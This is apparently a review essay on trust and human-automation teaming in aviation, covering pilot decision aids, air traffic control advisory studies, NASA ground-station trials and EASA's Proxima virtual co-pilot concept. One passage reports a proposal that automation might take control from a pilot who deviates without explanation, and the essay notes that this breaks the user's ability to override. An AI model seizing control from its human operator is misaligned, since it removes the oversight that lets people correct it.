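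*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which shows the condition, and nine had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays.

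The size of that loss gives pilots a reason to want to know when the aid might be wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested a neural network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. They argued that people who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide case by case whether to follow its advice, so their display showed the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than with information about overall reliability alone.

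This is more direct evidence than most studies of explanations provide, because the display changed with the system's estimate of its chances of success. A pilot could trust the same aid more on one approach and less on the next. An explanation that looks equally convincing every time doesn't help the pilot adjust trust in this way, even if it describes the method well.

A confidence display is only as useful as its figures are accurate. If a system reports 90% confidence on a hundred occasions, it should be right on about ninety of them. In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues report that showing confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but that the figures are often hard to calibrate well, and a model can be wrong with high confidence. If the camera system reported 90% in heavy rain when its real success rate was 70%, the pilot would keep using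 it instead of the source that works 80% of the time, and might also check it less.

Learned models are most likely to give misleading confidence figures when conditions differ from their training data. EASA's separate monitoring of operating conditions is useful for this reason, because it can warn the crew even if the model's confidence stays high. At Hanover, though, neither this monitoring nor the confidence figure would necessarily have warned the pilots. The weather and runways could have been within approved limits, and a high confidence figure could have been accurate if Hanover was best by the system's own criteria. A confidence figure applies only to the question the system was built to answer, which may be narrower than the pilot's question.

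Pilots also need to know what to do when the confidence figure falls. EASA asks that training and instructions include procedures for handling low confidence, and these procedures matter as much as the display. Telling a pilot at 200 feet that confidence has dropped from 92% to 81% mainly gives them something else to interpret. A rule such as "below 85%, go around" would be easier to use, provided someone had worked out beforehand why 85% was the right limit.

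### Advice in the controller's own style

Researchers have tested whether air traffic controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done. Hilburn, Westin, Borst and others call this resemblance strategic conformance. In the MUFASA project, Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted these replays more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, compared with other advice.

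The controllers' reactions show that they like their own solutions, not that their trust is well calibrated. A system that copies a controller may also copy the controller's mistakes, and the controller would probably accept those too. Agreement between the controller and the system then adds little evidence that either is right, as when one cockpit indicator repeats another's false alarms.

A later project, MAHALO, combined conformance with transparency. Its paper *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes four combinations of the two. A system high in both is "perfect AI", which does "the right thing" for reasons the controller understands. A system with low conformance does "a strange thing", even when the controller understands why. This labelling assumes that the controller's preferred solution is right, but a second opinion should be able to question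 that solution.

Westin and colleagues describe the main experiments, in Italy and Sweden. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32. Each first solved 36 conflicts between aircraft by hand so the researchers could learn their preferences. A few weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that gave three kinds of advice: personal advice based on the controller's own solutions, group advice based on the solutions of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice that ignored controllers' preferences.

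The advice also came at three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest also explained the solution in text, including how far apart the aircraft would be when they passed.

Controllers' agreement with the advice varied between the two countries and between the two conflicts:

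| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Highest for optimised advice | No overall difference between the three kinds |
| Sweden | Higher for personal and optimised advice than for group advice | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimised advice |

Part of the explanation is that the optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart and came early, while in Sweden it aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles and came later. The personal advice was also less tailored to each controller than its name suggests. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers hadn't solved it the same way each time.

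Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. Their results support the narrower claim that controllers tended to respond better to optimised advice when its separation distance was close to the one they preferred. A designer could apply this finding by letting controllers set their preferred distance within safe limits, without having to imitate each controller.

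Transparency had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to fall as transparency increased. The researchers suggest that controllers who can see the intended distance can also see that it differs from the one they prefer. They therefore argue that transparency should aim to increase understanding, which may lead people to reject advice as well as accept it. This is a better aim than EASA's "reinforce trust", but the experiment doesn't test it fully because the researchers didn't design any of the advice to be unsafe. A controller who changed a separation of 10 miles to 7 was expressing a preference rather than correcting an error, so the study can't show whether explanations would help controllers notice a dangerous instruction.

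### Explanations for a cockpit adviser

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which began as a way to help crews choose an alternate airport in an emergency. In a master's thesis, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) extended it to normal flight. The new version monitors the route and destination and alerts pilots to problems such as strong crosswinds or a runway closure.

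Ternus compared two versions of the interface with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. Nine had pages that explained the messages and airport ratings, and nine did not. She matched the groups by age and attitude to AI, and each pilot completed two scenarios. On one general question about trust, both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 after the first scenario and 3.78 after the second.

The other questionnaires gave similar results. The only significant difference in trust was in pilots' ratings of whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second scenario, pilots with explanations averaged 3.78 and those without averaged 2.67. The explanations may have helped pilots judge their own trust without increasing it. But the questionnaires had around 40 items on trust, so one significant difference could easily have appeared by chance.

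The poster abstract *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) concludes that transparency doesn't necessarily increase trust but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. Like the 2024 experiment, the poster compares two versions of the DLR system, and it may use the same data, so it isn't clearly independent support. In the 2024 experiment, the only evidence of this benefit was the pilots' own opinion. Ternus wrote the system's messages herself and didn't measure the quality of the pilots' decisions, so there was no record of success and failure for judging whether a trust score of 3.67 was too high, too low or about right.

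Pilots' wish for explanations is also a poor guide to whether explanations correct trust. Seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more detail, even though one group already had the explanatory pages. More detail might have helped, but people can feel better informed without getting better at spotting errors.

More recent work still focuses mainly on how much pilots trust automation. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) tested a digital assistant, AIR-DA, with 21 commercial pilots as part of the European project JARVIS. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, one question was how much information pilots need about the AI "to build sufficient trust". This matters to airlines because nobody benefits from an assistant that pilots refuse to use. But a designer could also get pilots to trust a poor assistant, so the answer is useful only alongside a measure of how often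 pilots are right to follow the assistant.

### Training before the emergency

Explanations and confidence displays both require pilots to adjust their trust while they are working, and pilots may not want to do this in an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness (2022)*, an exploratory study of two prototype diversion aids, found that pilots demanded guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to calibrate their trust at the moment of an emergency. No designer can guarantee that a system will never be wrong, but the pilots' objection to the timing was reasonable, because a pilot dealing with an engine failure has little attention to spare for judging software.

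EASA calls what pilots learn about a system in advance "latent explainability". A pilot who knows from training how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without a message on a screen. This suits conventional automation well. If the pilots of Asiana flight 214 had known that HOLD mode left them to control the thrust, they would have needed only to see the mode's name. For a learned model, pilot training can cover only the data the model uses, the conditions it was built for and the kinds of error it has made in tests.

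Ternus argues that using an adviser on normal flights also lets pilots compare its advice with what happens, and so calibrate their trust before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in interviews, in which nine pilots said that continuous support helped them get to know the system and improved their situational awareness.

Everyday use teaches pilots little about rare failures. If a system gives bad advice once in 1,000 uses, fewer than one pilot in ten will have encountered a failure after 100 uses, and the rest will have seen a perfect record. Pilots may also miss a failure that has no consequences, such as a recommendation for an unsuitable airport on a flight that never needs to divert.

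Instructors can fill this gap by putting failures into simulator sessions, but if the system fails in one exercise out of four, a crew may conclude that it is far less reliable than it really is. Lee and See's review suggests that trust recovers slowly after faults. It would help to tell the crew the true failure rate and to choose failures with a recognisable cause, so that pilots learn when to doubt the system. For example, pilots who see a camera fail in heavy rain can use that knowledge on their next rainy approach, whereas a random failure mostly lowers their trust.

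The Hanover scenario would make a good exercise because the system makes no calculation error and displays no warning, so the crew has to notice that the table leaves out traffic. An instructor could then ask what else is missing from the table. This training resembles the lesson that worked best in Skitka's experiment, though that lesson didn't reduce omission errors.

Crews could also reach their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, as some pilots in the diversion study suggested. One compared this to the good practice of a captain asking for the first officer's view before giving their own, so that the answer is independent. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier experiments show that delaying recommendations can reduce overreliance, but that people dislike the delay and get no help while they are deciding. The delay would be reasonable when an airport an hour ahead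 closes. With less time, the crew would depend on what they had already learned about when to doubt a recommendation.

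## What happened when systems were given a share of the crew's work?

Researchers have given automated systems some of a crew's tasks, mostly in simulators and with few participants. Pilots and dispatchers generally liked these systems, but researchers rarely measured whether decisions improved. EASA's virtual co-pilot, the most ambitious example of collaboration, exists only as a concept.

### What a second pilot contributes

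NASA's work on teaming grew out of research into flying airliners with one pilot. The researchers first had to find out what would be lost by removing the second pilot. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reviews the six experiments that followed.

In the first, ten two-pilot crews handled problems that required a diversion, both side by side and at separate stations. When they were apart, pilots became unsure who had control of the aircraft, whether their colleague was entering an altitude, and whether a task was finished. Pilots who share a cockpit often settle such questions with a glance or a nod.

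In the second experiment, NASA put the captain of each of 18 crews in a simulator and the first officer at a ground station. It gave them shared charts, a video link and indicators of who was responsible for what. Crews communicated more, and shared more information relevant to their decisions, when they had the indicators. But when a captain asked for help, the first officer stopped rerouting other flights around storms, which was also part of their job. NASA concluded that anyone helping an aircraft in trouble should first hand over their other flights.

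The third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, tested whether the helper needs to know the flight beforehand. Some helpers had been following the aircraft before the problem arose, and others took it over with only a brief message. Their performance didn't differ, which suggests that good displays can bring a newcomer up to date fairly quickly.

Automation took over a large part of the monitoring only in the fourth experiment. Five dispatchers and five pilots each followed many aircraft, using software that raised alerts and recommended diversion airports. They found it useful, but some distrusted its risk ratings. One participant didn't know whether it was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. Complaints like this led NASA to try making the automation behave more like a teammate.

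### Plays, working agreements and two-way communication

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner is software that recommends airports. It rates each one on factors such as risk, fuel, distance, weather and medical facilities, then combines the ratings into a score. NASA built three teaming features around it.

The first was the play, a term borrowed from team sports. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* describes plays as predefined but dynamic sequences of tasks. When an operator selects the "medical emergency" play, the planner starts with weights suited to that emergency, and a checklist shows the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne's airport was only 3 nautical miles from a trauma centre.

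*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* defines working agreements as packages of goals, procedures and responsibilities that people specify in advance and can put into effect quickly. Responsibility can depend on conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then ask the pilot whether to continue. An agreement can also set how much a new route must reduce cost or risk before the system proposes it, so that the system doesn't interrupt the pilot whenever the wind shifts.

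An agreement could move tasks to the automation when the pilot's workload rises. Shively and colleagues warn that a busy pilot may not notice that a task has moved, and that an alert would add to the workload. They suggest letting the pilot start the change by voice or with a button. This would avoid the problem on Asiana flight 214, where the crew became responsible for speed control without knowing it.

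Working agreements fall between EASA's two forms of teaming. The division of tasks changes during the flight, as in collaboration, but follows rules that people set beforehand, as in cooperation. If the crew writes those rules in a briefing an hour before take-off, the division depends on the crew's choices as well as on the developer and the events of the flight.

Two-way communication was the third feature. The planner displayed its factors and their weights, and the operator could move sliders to change the weights and request new recommendations. A simple weighted average shows what this can achieve. Suppose that airport A scores 9 out of 10 for medical care and 5 for flying time, while airport B scores 5 and 8:

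| Weight on medical care | Weight on flying time | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 70% | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The recommendation changes from A to B once the weight on medical care falls below about 43%. An operator can move the slider to find this threshold and see how much the choice depends on a judgement about priorities.

Sliders limit what a pilot can tell the planner, though. Shively and colleagues want two-way communication partly because a pilot may have better information than the automation about the hospitals near an airport. A pilot who knows that the trauma centre near airport A has closed can't enter that fact with a slider. Lowering the weight on medical care would make it count for less at every airport.

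Shively and colleagues keep the human pilot as team leader, but suggest that automation might contact air traffic control, or in extreme cases take control, if a pilot deviates from the flight plan without a plausible explanation. A system that could prevent the pilot from taking back control would fall outside EASA's Level 2, in which users can always override the system.

### The ground station with and without teaming

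In 2016, NASA compared versions of the ground station with and without the teaming features. According to *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, the participants were four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each used both versions for 50 minutes, following up to 30 aircraft and making about six diversions per session. The researchers balanced the order, so half of the group presumably started with each version.

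The version without teaming still ranked airports, but it didn't display the planner's factors and weights, and the checklists were on paper. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, report the times from the same trial. In this table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the features had no effect:

| Measure | With teaming | Without | p-value |
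|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each change of flight plan | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | 0.026 |
| Part of it spent looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | 0.009 |
| Part spent looking at the traffic map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | 0.10 |
| Part spent looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | 0.06 |
| Confidence in their chosen diversions (1 to 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |
| Planner's diversions acceptable (1 to 9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
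| Would rely on the planner without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |

Participants took about 38 seconds longer over each change with the teaming features. Moving the sliders explains only part of this, because people who didn't move them still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds on average. Participants seem to have spent the rest of the extra time reading the planner's reasons. That may be worthwhile when an airport closes an hour ahead, but it is a serious delay when there is a fire in the wheel well, one of the emergencies in the trial.

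Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but their results don't answer the question. It is therefore unclear whether better decisions justified the participants' greater confidence, or whether the features made them more confident without making them more accurate. The drop in time spent on other displays may be a warning sign, because those displays included flight instruments and airport charts that could have helped participants catch a mistake by the planner. With only six participants, the drop could also be due to chance.

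The ratings were much more favourable. All six preferred the teaming version, with an average rating of 8.5 on a scale where 9 was the strongest preference for it. They also reported a lower workload during the sessions, but they were reluctant to let the planner make diversion decisions for them. One said it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

They also used the sliders unevenly. Five of the six adjusted the weights for the lavatory fire, two for bad weather at an airport, and one each for the wheel well fire and the medical emergency.

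The trial can't show which feature made the difference, because the electronic checklist, the displayed factors and the sliders were all introduced together. The two accounts also disagree about whether both versions gave reasons for the recommended airport. Brandt and colleagues say a window on the map gave them in both, while Strybel and colleagues list them only for the teaming version. With six participants, the trial can establish little more than the conclusion of Shively's (2017) summary for a NATO working group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, that the data suggest "potential advantages and disadvantages".

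### The same tools in the cockpit

NASA then put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three emergencies with the teaming features and three without them. They again preferred the teaming version, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in situation awareness, workload, trust or the time taken to resolve the emergencies. In the ground trial, workload had been lower and times longer with the teaming features.

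The cockpit results don't support the claim in the same paper's abstract that the features produce more trust when it is appropriate and less when it isn't. Testing that claim would require comparing pilots' trust when the planner is right with their trust when it is wrong, and the paper reports no such comparison.

Pilots made little use of the chance to negotiate. Five of the twelve never moved a slider, and two did so in only one scenario. Pilots were also less willing to follow the planner when an emergency was severe. In the most severe scenarios, four pilots accepted its first choice and four rejected every recommendation when they had the teaming features. Without the features, six accepted its first choice and three rejected every recommendation. Pilots may have had no time to work through the options on a tablet, or they may already have had an airport in mind.

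By EASA's definitions, this was closer to cooperation than to collaboration, because the automation could do checklist tasks but only the operator could carry out a diversion. It was also not an AI-based system in EASA's sense. According to Battiste and colleagues, its programmers supplied its knowledge and it only mimicked intelligence. NASA later took the approach beyond airliners. *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (Shively, July 2021) lists firefighting and the control of several vehicles at once among its applications.

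### Proxima, a co-pilot on paper

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it found "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee invented one. The invented system, Proxima, is a virtual co-pilot for large airliners with a single pilot. It had already appeared in the 2023 draft. EASA presents it as a first description of what Level 2B might do at its full potential.

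In the main scenario, a single pilot is descending towards Frankfurt on a flight from Paris when the automatic flight control system fails. The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Proxima can take on other work in the meantime:

- extending the landing gear and configuring the aircraft for landing
- entering the route into the flight management system
- talking to air traffic control
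- identifying failures and managing them.

Proxima bases how much help it gives on the pilot's actions and its estimates of the pilot's workload and fatigue. EASA's list of possible inputs includes speech, gestures, eye movements, grip on the controls, sweating, and signals from the heart and brain. Proxima also checks for differences between its information and the information available to the pilot.

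That last function would be valuable, but as worded it doesn't cover what happened at San Francisco, where the displays showed the information but the pilots hadn't taken it in. Proxima would have to use its eye tracking or ask the pilot a question to detect that kind of mismatch.

Pilot incapacitation would be harder still to handle. EASA wants Proxima to detect it and adapt its support. But Level 2B depends on a pilot who supervises the system and can override it, so Proxima would have to work beyond Level 2B in the emergency when a single pilot most needs a colleague. EASA doesn't say whether Proxima would then land the aircraft alone, hand control to someone on the ground, or do something else.

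Parts of the description are also unfinished. EASA writes that the autopilot is lost, then has Proxima monitor "the still functioning" autopilot. The paragraph on expected benefits, about understanding radio frequencies when the audio is poor, repeats the one EASA wrote for its much simpler frequency-suggestion example. Proxima illustrates what EASA means by collaboration, but it provides no evidence that collaboration works.

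The final version of Issue 02 also includes a real experimental system, which Boeing is studying with EASA. The system listens to an airport controller's taxi instructions, reads them back over the radio and plans a route. After the crew confirms the route, the system steers the aircraft to the runway or gate, using a laser sensor to detect obstacles. The crew watches and can take over.

In its paper, EASA classes this auto-taxi system as 2A, cooperation, because the tasks don't move between crew and system. But the system reads back the controller's instruction without waiting for the crew's approval. EASA admits that this leaves the crew with only partial authority, a mark of 2B, but argues that one such feature shouldn't raise the level and that a system belongs at the level it matches most closely. This is sensible for a readback, which the crew can hear and correct, but it is hard to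 reconcile with EASA's advice elsewhere to assume the higher level when in doubt. A company with a borderline system could cite whichever passage suits it.

Boeing presented the system at EASA's AI Days in August 2025. The paper describes how the system should work but leaves the results for a later report.

### Assistants from European research projects

Several European projects have built assistants for pilots or controllers, and they vary in how much of the work the assistant takes over.

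CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* covers the first 18 months of SafeTeam, a project that began in July 2022. In that time, the project wrote design principles and defined two digital assistants with the help of pilots and controllers. One measures the complexity of traffic in a section of airspace, including how aircraft might interact, so that supervisors can plan controllers' workload. The other warns a crew that its approach is unstable, as Asiana's was at 500 feet. The project planned to test the second assistant with several crews in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich, but had no results by the end of 2023.

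As described, both assistants inform people and leave them to act. That would place them at Level 1, although the project's design principles are about cooperation. An assistant that only warns may still be useful, but a successful test of it would provide little evidence about sharing tasks.

JARVIS and DARWIN come closer to the idea of a digital crew member. Collins Aerospace leads JARVIS, and Honeywell leads DARWIN, whose full name refers to digital assistants for reducing workload and for collaboration. Both projects featured at the 2025 AI Days, but EASA's account of the event included no test results. The later JARVIS trial examined what pilots need to know to trust an assistant, but answering that question wouldn't show whether a crew and an assistant can safely exchange tasks.

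HAIKU's diversion assistant was meant to be the most collaborative of these systems, but the experts' predictions about safety culture can't show how crews would behave with it in an emergency.

### Measuring trust in a combat aircraft

In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The X-62A had safety pilots on board, but they never had to switch the AI off, according to DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme.

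DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme also set out to measure trust. In *Collaborative Air Combat Autonomy Program Makes Strides* (2021), the agency described flights in an L-29 jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's commands, so that the AI appeared to the pilot in the back seat to be flying. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses while that pilot worked on other tasks. This is a clever way to study trust before the software is ready to control an aircraft, but physical responses can have many causes besides distrust.

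Few findings on trust have been published from these flights, and there seems to be nothing comparable to the interviews with F-16 pilots about automatic ground collision avoidance. The safety pilots left the AI on, which is an encouraging sign of how it flew. But this doesn't show how closely they were watching it, or whether a squadron pilot with other work to do would watch it as closely.

### One pilot during cruise

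EASA uses the term "extended minimum-crew operations" for flights where one pilot is on duty during cruise while the other rests. Airbus and Dassault Aviation had both been developing aircraft with such flights in mind.

In its 2025 assessment, EASA rejected having one pilot fly while the other rests in current cockpits, largely because of human limitations. The pilot on duty might make a mistake that nobody cross-checks, become drowsy, fall ill or need the toilet. The resting pilot could take several minutes to think clearly after being woken. European airliners still need two pilots. Pilot associations welcomed EASA's conclusion, which matched their own objections.

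The assessment gives a useful list of what an AI teammate would have to do, though it didn't test one. It seems an automated system could check a pilot's entries, and it may also be able to detect that a pilot has collapsed. Flying safely until the other pilot is fully awake is a much larger task, and the automation might have no effective human supervisor during those minutes. Developers who want to use a Level 2 system to justify having one pilot at the controls in cruise would have to explain who supervises it during that time.

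### Has anyone compared cooperation with collaboration?

No trial described here compares EASA's two forms of teaming using the same task, people and underlying software. NASA compared a planner with and without teaming features, but the operator made and carried out the decisions in both versions.

*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), a flight simulator study, comes closer. In it, people who weren't pilots carried out a maritime surveillance mission with an automated pilot. In one mode, the automated pilot followed waypoints, and the operator had to intervene to keep the aircraft away from danger. Slides by Agbeyibor (2024) on what appears to be the same study describe help with avoiding the zones that enemy weapons could reach. Participants liked this help because they kept full authority over navigation and could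 concentrate on longer-term planning.

This resembles the difference between 2A and 2B in one respect, since responsibility for the aircraft's safety is shared in the second case. But the operator kept full authority over where to go, which EASA associates with cooperation. Agbeyibor warns that the experiment's design limits comparison of the modes, and that participants' earlier experience with AI affected how they saw the automation. The results show that people wanted help without giving up authority, but are weaker evidence about which arrangement is safer.

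Military teams have had some success with flexible task allocation. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternating between missions with and without a support system that cued them to switch tasks and allowed tasks to move between team members. They performed better relative to their workload with the system, though the benefit depended on their role and team. The cues alone might have produced the improvement, because they were introduced together with the flexible allocation.

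Research outside aviation suggests that closer teaming may not help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

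Choosing a diversion airport is a decision task, so the average is discouraging. But in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is closer to Level 1B than to either form of teaming. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, as a 2A system does, too few to show a clear effect.

The analysis also implies that aviation researchers should compare the choices a pilot and a planner make together with the choices each makes alone, which is a harder test than they have usually applied. In NASA's ground-station trial, every participant had the planner in both conditions, and neither published account includes scores for the airports the planner would have chosen by itself.
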